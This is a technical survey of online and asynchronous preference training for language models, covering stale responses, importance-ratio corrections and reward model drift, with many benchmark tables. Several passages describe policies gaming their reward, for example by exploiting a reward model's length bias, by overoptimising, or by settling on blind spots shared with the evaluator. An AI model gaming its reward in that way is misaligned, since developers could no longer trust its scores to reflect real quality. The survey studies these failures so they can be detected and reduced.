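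| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | unstable | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
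| DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s=1$ | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On maths, generating new responses every 100 updates worked as well as generating them at every update. The scores, from 57.2 to 58.9, are hard to distinguish because the standard errors are a little over one point. On AlpacaEval 2 with the GPT-4 Turbo judge, generating new responses every 10 updates ($s=10$) produced 97% of the improvement from generating them at every update ($s=1$), while offline training produced 46%.

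Results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, are less clear. With GPT-4o as the judge, $s=10$ scored closer to offline training than to $s=1$. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, $s=10$ and $s=1$ scored almost the same. An interval of 10 may therefore reduce performance on harder requests.

The maths arms also differed in a second way. The online and semi-online runs refreshed DPO's reference model along with the generating copy, while the offline run kept the original. This loosens the KL penalty, which then counts only the distance the policy has moved since the last refresh. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, work out by how much. If the policy reaches the ideal solution in each of $T$ rounds and then becomes the new reference, the result is

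$$\pi_T(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ thus have the same target policy as one round at $\beta=0.01$. The offline maths run had both older responses and a tighter penalty, and either could have limited its performance. Only the open-ended runs isolate the effect of response age, because their reference stayed fixed.

### Why 100 updates was too long for open-ended tasks

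The number of prompts is probably part of the reason. Each open-ended update used 32 prompts, so the 1,000 prompts lasted about 32 updates. At $s=100$, the policy would go through them all three times while still learning from the same old copy of itself. The maths task had about 257,000 problems and used 64 per update, so 100 updates covered only 2.5% of them.

The open-ended run also used a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which left its policy freer to move away from its reference, so it could probably change more in 100 updates than the maths policy did. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. The interval can't be the only factor, because the offline run never refreshed its responses and still improved on the starting model, though its score comes from its best checkpoint.

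### Instability that fresh responses don't prevent

Several problems in these experiments appeared even at $s=1$, the most dramatic being length collapse. On the maths task with a fixed reference model, a policy trained with online DPO could suddenly start producing very short responses, and its reward on held-out problems fell. Faster training made this more likely. Early in training, the policy's short responses were correct more often than its long ones, so the preference pairs may have trained it to favour short answers. When the reference was refreshed, responses gradually grew longer instead. It isn't clear why refreshing helps, since it loosens the KL penalty.

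Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also fell sharply on maths at every interval except offline. The offline run may have had an undetected fall, since its entropy was measured on the stored responses and not on what the policy would have written. As entropy falls, the policy's attempts at a problem become more alike, which leaves fewer differences to learn from. Adding an entropy bonus to the training objective did not reliably keep entropy stable. Entropy fell less on the open-ended task, perhaps because the reward for that task varies by degrees, whereas a maths answer is either right or wrong.

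On the open-ended task, responses grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. Lanchantin and colleagues left the training reward unchanged but selected checkpoints by reward divided by response length. They could also have added a length penalty to the loss or trained a less biased reward model. Generating fresh responses didn't prevent losses on other tasks either. Online training on user requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both tasks together raised it from 47.4 to 57.3, with a slightly higher AlpacaEval score than training on user requests alone.

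DPO runs also diverged suddenly, and a setting in the optimiser, Adam, turned out to matter. Adam changes each weight by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ is a running average of its square. If a weight's gradient is steadily about $10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, the fraction is 0.99, so Adam takes almost a full-sized step on a gradient that may be mostly noise. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ the fraction is 0.01. A larger gradient of $10^{-3}$ still gets 0.91. Raising $\epsilon$ made the sudden failures less common. It also slows learning, which a developer can offset with a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping.

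Changing the loss had less effect. Adding a term that rewards imitating the preferred response did not help, and neither did training on every correct-incorrect pair in a group. For GRPO, dividing each response's loss by its length made training less stable.

### Letting generation and training overlap

In the simplest loop, generation and training alternate, and no update can start until the slowest response in the batch is finished. *Asynchronous* reinforcement learning runs both at once. A copy of the policy keeps generating responses while the policy trains on ones the copy finished earlier, so the training responses are always somewhat stale, some more than others.

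*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides this staleness into updates made while a response is being generated and updates made while it waits to be used in training. Suppose the copy starts a response with version 100 of the policy's weights, training has reached version 103 when the copy finishes, and the policy learns from the response at version 108. The response is then eight updates old, three from generation and five from waiting. Capping the age at eight updates slowed early learning noticeably compared with synchronous training, and tighter caps slowed it less.

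The time a response waits to be used is the easier part of the delay to reduce. If responses are generated faster than training can use them, they collect in a pool while the policy keeps changing. With 4,096 responses in the pool and 512 used per update, each one waits about eight updates. Generating more responses makes the wait longer without speeding up training.

Li and colleagues therefore discard surplus responses whenever the pool exceeds a target size. Dropping the oldest would remove too many hard problems, because their responses are long and age the most during generation. When calculating a response's age, their method, PACE, counts waiting time in full but discounts generation time if the updated policy still gives the earlier part of the response similar probabilities. On maths, it matched synchronous training with 47% less GPU time.

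### Importance ratios and clipping

PPO and GRPO correct for old responses with the *importance ratio*, written $\rho_i$ in GRPO's objective. If the copy chose a token 20% of the time and the current policy would choose it 40% of the time, the ratio is 2. The token then counts double, to make up for appearing half as often as it would in fresh responses.

For a whole response, the exact correction is the product of its token ratios. Small differences compound, so a ratio of 1.01 on each of 500 tokens gives a product of about 145. A few responses would then dominate the update. GRPO avoids this by applying each token's ratio separately, but this doesn't correct for how likely the current policy is to write the text before that token.

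The clipping ratio is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy of the policy that generated the response. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token stops influencing the policy when its ratio is above 1.2 and the update would raise it, or below 0.8 and the update would lower it. Few tokens reach these limits when responses are fresh, but the number grows as the copy falls behind the current policy.

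Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested an extreme case in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 1,024 updates before generating new responses. Standard clipping excluded more and more tokens from the updates, and average accuracy reached only 41.8%, compared with 47.3% when they generated new responses every 4 updates. With a much wider clipping range, from 0 to 5, the policy learned quickly at first but later collapsed.

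Before the collapse, the ratios on tokens from below-average responses fell sharply. Training was still lowering the probability of responses that the policy was already unlikely to write. Ignoring only the tokens with tiny ratios didn't prevent the collapse, but also ignoring the text after them did. Token-by-token correction doesn't account for the fact that later tokens can have ordinary ratios even though the current policy would almost never reach them.

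The remedy, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide clipping range and drops any below-average response that contains a token with a tiny ratio. With four rounds of generation in 4,096 updates, it reached 48.0% and reduced training time from 23.7 to 18.1 hours. It reached 46.1% with two rounds and 45.7% with one, so occasionally generating new responses still helped. On a newer 8-billion-parameter model, μ-GRPO scored two points below standard GRPO. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they would not show a late collapse.

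### When plain GRPO breaks down

In other experiments, training became unstable much sooner. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on maths in *GAC*, with responses that were always 8, 16 or 32 updates old in a given run. The runs collapsed near steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively, and none recovered. Training on fresh responses stayed stable.

With fresh responses, each gradient update pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the one before, with a cosine similarity near zero. With stale responses, the similarity rose before the reward fell, at about step 180 for a staleness of 8 and step 80 for a staleness of 16, so it served as an early warning. Sixteen equal steps move the policy about four step lengths in total if their directions are unrelated, but sixteen if they all point the same way. Stale training can therefore overshoot even when each step is a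 safe size.

Xu and colleagues use the same measurement to control updates. When the similarity passes a threshold, their method, gradient alignment control (GAC), shrinks the part of the update that repeats the previous direction. When the similarity is very high, GAC skips the update. For an 8-billion-parameter model at a staleness of 16, GAC reached an average accuracy of 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training and 48.0% for plain GRPO.

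Zhang and Zhang remove the importance ratio altogether. Their method, Gibbs-gap policy optimisation (GGPO), uses the same fact as DPO. At the ideal solution, a response's reward minus its KL cost is the same for every response to a prompt. GGPO computes this adjusted reward for each of the $m$ responses in a group,

$$R_i = r_i - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x)},$$

and minimises

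$$\beta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{R_i/\beta}\Big)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R_i,$$

which is zero only when all the $R_i$ are equal. The condition applies to any response, whoever wrote it, so old responses need no reweighting.

GGPO's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% when its reference model was refreshed every 8 to 128 updates, but was only 33.0% with the original reference throughout. Plain GRPO scored about the same with a fixed or refreshed reference, which suggests that a developer should choose the reference schedule separately for each algorithm.

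### Stale responses and stale feedback

Once a response exists, its text can't be updated, but the feedback on it sometimes can. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncOPD*, study this in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes responses and a teacher model gives feedback on each token. In the common version they focus on, the feedback is

$$A = \log q(a|s) - \log p(a|s),$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token $a$ after the text $s$.

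Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gave it 0.1 when it generated the response. The feedback is 1.61, which strongly favors raising the token's probability. If the student's probability has reached 0.5 by the time it trains on the response, the correct feedback is zero, and at 0.7 it is −0.34. In both cases, the old value would still favor raising the probability. Recomputing the feedback requires only the current student's probability and the stored teacher score, with no new call to the teacher.

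Kang and colleagues found that recomputing the feedback worked best when they kept the importance ratio but didn't clip it. With this method, each doubling of staleness lowered accuracy on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) by about 0.4 percentage points. With the original feedback, the drop was 1.4 points with clipping and 3.7 without. Clipping helps when outdated feedback would cause excessive updates, but it discards useful information once the feedback is current. Their asynchronous system processed 1.6 to 3.8 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training, at comparable accuracy.

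A frozen annotator's label also stays valid as the policy changes, because it depends only on the prompt and the response. But the advantage goes out of date, because it compares the score with what the policy usually achieves. Suppose two of the old copy's eight responses were correct. GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of 1.73. If the current policy would get six of eight right, the advantage should be 0.58. GRPO needs new responses to recompute the advantage.

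Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, address this in PPO, where a second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the text so far. The advantage of a token depends partly on how the response continues, and an old policy wrote the continuation. Correcting the token's own ratio leaves that part untouched. Coupled off-policy correction (COPC) therefore also reweights the later tokens:

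$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j>t} \bar\rho_j\,\delta_j.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the change in predicted reward when the response reaches token $j$, plus any reward received there, and $\bar\rho_j$ is that token's ratio, clipped between 0.80 and 1.28. A continuation that the current policy would be less likely to write gets less weight.

This correction raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 50.3% on maths with a code tool, and from 40.8% to 44.6% on questions that need a search engine. Most other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training on the search task, as did COPC without the correction. Each training step took about 240 seconds on maths, compared with 411 for synchronous PPO. Final accuracy on AIME 2025 was similar when the maximum staleness was raised from 8 to 64 updates. Hu and colleagues ran that test only on their own method, so it doesn't show how much worse plain PPO would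 have done at 64.

### Why the reported limits differ

| Study and method | Age of responses, in updates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, plain GRPO | Always 8, 16 or 32 | Collapse near steps 220, 150 and 130 |
| Zhang and Zhang, plain GRPO | 0 to 63 | About the same accuracy as with 0 to 7 |
| Zhang and Zhang, plain GRPO | 0 to 127 | 39.0%, down from 42.6% with 0 to 7 |
| Tian and colleagues, plain GRPO | 0 to 1,023 | 41.8%, down from 47.3% with 0 to 3 |
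| Xu and colleagues, GAC | Always 16 | 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for fresh responses |
| Hu and colleagues, COPC | Up to 64 | Similar to a maximum of 8 |
| Zhang and Zhang, GGPO | 0 to 127 | 46.4%, compared with 46.6% with 0 to 7 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study counts staleness. A constant lag of 32 means that every response is 32 updates old. If responses are refreshed every 64 updates, their ages run from 0 to 63, and the policy regularly gets fresh ones. The average age is about 32 in both cases, yet plain GRPO collapsed in one study and did not in the other.

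The KL penalty may explain some of the remaining difference. Zhang and Zhang's GRPO runs penalised distance from the starting model, while Xu and colleagues' GRPO objective has no such term. The models and training data also differed, so a limit on staleness from one study doesn't carry over to another training setup. Nearly all of these experiments used programs to check answers. A learned evaluator could fail sooner, because a policy that moves far between refreshes may also find responses that the evaluator scores wrongly.

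### Choosing an interval

1. Run briefly at $s=1$ and measure how long the training machines wait for responses and labels. In Tian and colleagues' asynchronous GRPO run they were idle 24% of the time. If they rarely wait, a larger interval gains little.
2. Work out how much of the prompt set one interval covers. For Lanchantin and colleagues, the longest interval that worked covered 2.5% of the prompts on maths and 32% on the open-ended task, and the one that failed covered 320%.
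3. Try $s=10$ for DPO and $s=4$, a common default, for GRPO. Before letting GRPO's responses get more than about eight updates old, add one of the corrections above.
4. Compare the result with the $s=1$ run on new prompts, using a judge other than the training evaluator. Compare after equal numbers of updates and after equal training time. Continue to the planned length, because Xu and colleagues' run at a staleness of 8 looked healthy for about 200 steps.
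5. Double $s$ if quality holds, and go back if it drops. Keep the reference schedule unchanged during these tests, since it affects the results on its own.

Several measurements can show that the interval is too long before accuracy falls.

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Consecutive gradients become more alike | Updates are adding up in one direction and may overshoot |
| The share of clipped tokens keeps growing between refreshes | The policy is learning less and less from each response |
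| Ratios fall well below 1 on tokens from below-average responses | The policy is still suppressing text it no longer writes |
| Finished responses pile up in the pool | Responses are ageing without speeding up training |

A common check is the average difference between the token probabilities of the policy and those of the copy that generated the responses, but it can miss the problem. In Zhang and Zhang's GRPO runs, the difference barely changed between 8 and 128 updates per refresh, even though accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Clipping probably blocked the updates that would have widened it. Falling entropy isn't a reliable sign either, because it also happens at $s=1$.

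If a run fails, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the problem began and continue at $s=1$. If the run fails again, old responses are probably not the main cause, and the developer can check the labels next.

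## Reward model drift and retraining

Fresh responses are of limited use if reward model drift makes their scores unreliable.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* while training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A rater picked the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour, a reward model learned from these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agent trained to maximise the reward model's score. The clips normally came from throughout training, but in one test they came only from the beginning.

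The agents in that test did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally could go on indefinitely. An untrained player rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many points lost and few won. Labelling errors can't explain the failure, because a program labelled the clips by checking which one had earned more of the game's real reward.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to language models. Its online version keeps collecting labels on new samples and periodically retrains the reward model. Standard RLAIF does not retrain the reward model, and Tang and colleagues found that their frozen preference model became less accurate on the policy's new responses.

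### Why more labels don't cure it

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why the obvious remedy, a larger dataset, can fail even if the dataset is unlimited.

Let $\pi_1$ be the starting policy and $\pi_t$ the current one. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\phi$ on pairs of responses from a policy $\pi$.

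Suppose a developer could label endless pairs from $\pi_1$. Training would then find $\phi^\circ$, the parameters with the lowest loss on the starting policy's responses. But the next policy update needs $\phi^*$, the parameters with the lowest loss on the current policy's responses. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\phi^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\phi^*),$$

and the two sides are normally equal only before the first update. Extra labels from $\pi_1$ bring the reward model closer to $\phi^\circ$, which is no longer the best fit.

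The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent the rater's preferences exactly, which is almost certainly true if the model is much simpler than the rater. If it could, the same parameters would be best for every policy's responses, and enough labels would solve the problem.

For example, suppose raters prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can learn only a straight-line relation between length and score. If the starting policy writes summaries of 40 to 90 words, the best-fitting line slopes upward, and more labels on such summaries would not change that. Once the policy writes summaries of around 200 words, the reward model ranks every pair of them in the wrong order, and training makes them even longer. A line fitted to summaries of that length would slope downward.

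A separate error can arise if the dataset is too small to determine even $\phi^\circ$ accurately. Labelling new responses addresses both problems. Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the poor fit without new labels.

### Reweighting the old labels

Importance weighting, which PPO and GRPO use on old responses, can also correct the reward model's loss. Each stored pair counts in proportion to how much likelier the current policy is to write it than the starting policy was:

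$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_w|x)\,\pi_t(y_l|x)}{\pi_1(y_w|x)\,\pi_1(y_l|x)}.$$

The probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ cancels because it doesn't depend on which policy generated the responses. Multiplying each stored pair's loss by $w$ and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}$, so retraining on the weighted loss is meant to find $\phi^*$. Ackermann and colleagues call this off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM).

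The raw weights can be enormous. If the log-ratios of a pair's two responses add up to 50, its weight is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A pair with a total of 40 gets about 1/22,000 of that weight, so a single pair can determine the whole fit. The weighted reward model approaches the best fit as the dataset grows, but the error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight. Part of the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight requires 100 times as many pairs.

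Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns $5 \times 10^{21}$ into 1.05. In the language-model experiments, they also replaced the denominator with a mixture of the two policies. If $P_1$ and $P_t$ are a pair's probabilities under the starting and current policies, the weight becomes

$$w = \left(\frac{P_t}{0.9\,P_1 + 0.1\,P_t}\right)^{0.001}.$$

This weight can't exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002, however likely the pair has become. A pair with a log-ratio of −50 gets a weight of 0.95. The correction is therefore a very weak version of the one in the derivation, and it only slightly reduces the influence of pairs that the policy no longer generates.

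The method works in stages:

1. Train the policy on 100,000 of its own responses with the current reward model.
2. Compute how likely the new policy is to write each stored response, and retrain the reward model on the stored labels with the resulting weights.
3. Reset PPO's value network, which learned to predict the old reward model's scores, and the optimiser's running averages.
4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate near it.
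5. Return to the first step.

Training a 1-billion-parameter policy in three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. Each retraining took 52 minutes, including 10 to compute the weights. Shorter stages gave worse final results, perhaps because the new value network was inaccurate for roughly its first 20,000 responses. GRPO has no value network, so it may tolerate more frequent retraining, but the experiments don't test this.

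The method divides by the starting policy's probability for each stored response. A dataset such as UltraFeedback has no single starting policy because its responses come from 17 models.

### How much the weights contribute

In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters. It labelled about 278,000 pairs for training and judged the finished policies' responses against reference responses. The table shows the policies' win rates. For summaries, ordinary PPO trained on as many responses as the three-stage method.

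| Policy and task | DPO | PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

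The gains are large on summaries and small on chat. Only the first row averages several runs, and its standard deviations are two to three points for PPO and OCRM. In a test closer to RLAIF, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The win rate was 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% after two stages and 70.4% after three.

These figures include the effects of the new KL reference and the resets as well as the weights. Ackermann and colleagues tested each one separately in single runs with Pythia 1B on summarization.

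| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference, which leaves the reward model unchanged, accounts for 7.9 points of the two-stage method's 9.0-point gain. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. If the version with only the new reference trained for as long as the three-stage method, it is fairer to compare it with 71.7%, and the retrained reward model then accounts for 4.2 points.

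A moving reference loosens the KL penalty, as does a smaller $\beta$. Ackermann and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ and found that tuning it improved PPO, but not to the level of the full method.

None of the versions retrained the reward model with equal weights, which matters because the actual weights were so close to equal. Two reward models trained on the same data usually have somewhat different quirks, so a policy that has learned to exploit one may lose part of that advantage when another replaces it, whatever the weights. The results for different exponents don't show whether the weights made a difference either. The win rate was about 74% with exponents of 0.001 and 0.01 but 70% with 0.003, so differences of four points may be noise.

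The derivation gives a sound reason to expect drift, but there is little evidence that reweighting is what fixes it. A developer with a stored dataset should probably try moving the KL reference first, because that takes almost no effort.

Dataset size also matters. DPO and weighted preference optimisation (WPO), a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to generate, did better than PPO and OCRM when labels were scarce, but PPO and OCRM did better when labels were plentiful. This fits poorly with the idea that learning to judge responses takes less data than learning to write them, which would give reward models their greatest advantage when labels are few. One possible reason is that a poor reward model does more damage when the policy can generate new responses that exploit its errors, whereas DPO trains only on the stored responses.

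### New labels in rounds

The more direct remedy is to label the policy's new responses and train a new reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how best to do this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the responses, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. The 7-billion-parameter model also provided the measure of true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the trained reward models had 70 or 160 million.

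Quality collapsed after a single round once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, but no version in the comparison of data strategies collapsed this way with four rounds. The reward models' scores also came closer to true quality with each round. Most versions improved little after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Every version collected the same number of labels per round but trained the new reward model on a different set of them. Training on all the labels so far worked best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200. Training on only the newest labels did worse, as did training on a sample from all rounds that kept the dataset the same size. Since the labels already exist, pooling them requires only extra reward model training.

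Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores or their weights. With the smaller reward models, this was no better overall than using the newest one alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the result from pooling the labels. Both methods require running every reward model on every response.

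The safest starting point for each round's policy was the original supervised fine-tuned model. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, even with a new reward model, because their entropy had fallen. Policies that started from an average of the previous policy's weights and its initial weights improved steadily, but this averaging couldn't correct runs that had badly overoptimised.

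In OCRM, by contrast, the policy continues from one stage to the next and still improves. The strength of the KL penalty may explain the difference. Ackermann and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, so Wolf and colleagues' policies could move much further before receiving a new reward model. Continuing seems reasonable if the policy hasn't yet begun to overoptimise, but if it has, a new reward model may come too late.

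### Labels from inside the training loop

Several methods avoid an annotator's fees by producing new labels from the policy and the reward model themselves. The difficulty is that a reward model can't correct its mistakes just by learning from its own scores. If two responses differ in score by $d$, and the label gives the first a probability $p$ of being better, then the gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ is

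$$\sigma(d) - p.$$

If $p$ is the reward model's own prediction, $\sigma(d)$, the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the model. If the label marks the higher-scoring response as the winner, then $p = 1$ and training widens the gap, whether the ranking was right or wrong. At a gap of 1, the gradient is −0.27 either way. To correct errors, a method has to use other information or filter out more wrong labels than right ones.

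**Agreement between responses.** Reward learning on policy (RLP), the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024), samples several responses to a prompt and groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains a high enough share of the responses, RLP labels one response from that group as preferred and one from another group as rejected. It then retrains the reward model on these pairs and the original human preference data. Another version trains the reward model to form better internal representations of the policy's responses, without creating labels.

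The threshold removes prompts on which the policy is inconsistent, and the human labels limit how far the reward model can move. But if the policy makes the same mistake in most of its responses, the mistake becomes the preferred answer. Agreement is also a weak sign of quality for summaries or advice, where many different responses can be good. Ackermann and colleagues built their own version of RLP and found that it beat PPO in only one of four settings. On summaries with Pythia 1B, its win rate was 57.1% and PPO's was 62.9%, and RLP's results varied widely between runs.

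*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on the assumption that training improves the policy. After a round of DPO, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the method labels the new policy's response "better". It retrains the reward model on these pairs, then trains the policy again with the new scores.

Three checks protect the labels. The method keeps the policy checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy on 2,000 test prompts, and training stops if that checkpoint wins less than 60% of the time. The method also discards a pair if the new response scores more than one standard deviation below the old one. It keeps pairs with a smaller drop, since the old reward model may be wrong about them.

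The old reward model supplies the scores for all three checks, and the policy has just been trained to maximise those scores. A response that exploits the old reward model would easily pass the checks, and the new reward model would then learn to prefer it. The checks are therefore better at catching a policy that has failed to improve its score than one that has improved it by exploiting the reward model.

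Even so, Shi and colleagues report good results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table compares its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores with those from repeated rounds of DPO under a fixed reward model.

| | Before training | One policy round | Two policy rounds | Three policy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 23.1 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| Mutual-Taught | 23.1 | 38.4 | 54.1 | – |

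After one round, before the reward model had changed, Mutual-Taught already led by 4.8 points, probably because of the checkpoint selection. The lead grew to 10.7 points after the update, so retraining may account for about 6 points of it. GPT-4, which played no part in the training, also preferred the responses chosen by the updated reward models over those chosen by the original. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the average score rose from 84.7 to 87.0, but nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions.

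The 60% rule worked in a separate test with four smaller rounds. The best checkpoint's win rate was between 63% and 68% in the first three rounds, then fell to 57.7% in the fourth, when the AlpacaEval score fell from 44.9 to 40.3. However, Shi and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the first round's win rate, so other developers may need a different one.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method that gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above this prediction as good and those that score below it as bad. It then trains the reward model to move the scores of both groups further from the predicted average, and trains the policy on the updated scores.

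SAVE ignores responses that score close to the prediction, because their labels are the least certain. The filter starts strict and loosens during training. A response counts only if its distance $a$ from the prediction satisfies

$$\sigma(|a|) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(1+\max\big(m_0-\tfrac{t}{T},\,0\big)\Big),$$

where $t/T$ is the fraction of training completed and $m_0$ is the initial margin. With $m_0 = 0.2$, for example, a response must start at least 0.41 points from the prediction. After a fifth of the run, the threshold is one half and every response passes. The filter therefore disappears well before the policy reaches its greatest distance from the reward model's original data. It also can't catch an error that the reward model makes with confidence.

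SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3. Further training on stored preferences reached 76.4, and SAVE with a frozen policy reached 76.5, so more than half of the gain depended on the policy changing. But the benchmarks use fixed responses, so they don't measure accuracy on the current policy's responses.

With a frozen reward model, GRPO lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's Arena-Hard score from 31.9 to 30.2. With SAVE, the score rose to 33.5. A new policy trained from the start with SAVE's final reward model scored slightly higher, at 33.9, which suggests that some of the reward model's improvement came too late to help the first policy.

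*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as an extra input. These are the numbers the policy's final layer computes while processing the response. In the experiments, pairs of responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels, so these states carry some information about quality.

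For each prompt, R2M takes the responses with the highest and lowest scores as a preference pair. It updates only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, and keeps the reward model's language model frozen. The hidden states start with no influence on the score and gain it gradually. These limits make sudden changes less likely and keep the compute low enough to retrain at every step. Late in training, the policy's responses become similar and so do their scores, so an extra loss term pushes the scores within a group apart, even when the responses are equally good.

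The labels still come from the reward model's own ranking, so any correction would have to come from the hidden states. Huang and colleagues report that adding R2M to RLOO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.9 to 6.1 points. Wang and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they tested R2M with GRPO on Qwen3, where the score rose from 51.7 to 52.0, compared with 53.3 for SAVE. They also trained an ordinary reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, without hidden states, and its average accuracy barely changed.

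| Method | Where the new labels come from | What limits bad labels | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an annotator | An annotator outside the loop | The annotator doesn't learn from the policy or the reward model | The annotator's own mistakes |
| RLP | The most common kind of response wins | A minimum group size, and the original human labels | A mistake that the policy makes consistently |
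| Mutual-Taught | The newer policy's response wins | Checkpoint selection, a score filter and a stopping rule | Responses that exploit the old reward model |
| SAVE | The reward model's score, compared with the predicted average | A filter on uncertain scores early in training | Confident errors, and any error once the filter has gone |
| R2M | The highest score in the group wins | Updates to a small part of the reward model | Confident errors |

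*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. All four methods without an annotator face this risk. Their benchmark gains show that the labels can be right often enough to help over a short run, but an annotator outside the training loop is a safer source of correction.

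### Deciding when to retrain

A developer can measure drift directly by labelling a small sample of the policy's new responses at intervals.

1. **Set a baseline.** Before training, sample two responses from the starting policy for each of 1,000 prompts that it won't train on. Have the annotator compare each pair in both orders and record how often the reward model picks the same winner.
2. **Repeat the check during training.** Use the current policy, the same annotator and the same instructions. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 points for one check and 1.9 for the difference between two, so a fall of about four points is unlikely to be chance.
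3. **Look separately at the highest-scoring responses.** The policy moves toward these, and Wolf and colleagues note that average scores can hide errors among them.
4. **If accuracy falls, train a candidate reward model.** Label a larger batch of current responses and hold back part of it. Train the candidate on the rest together with the old data.
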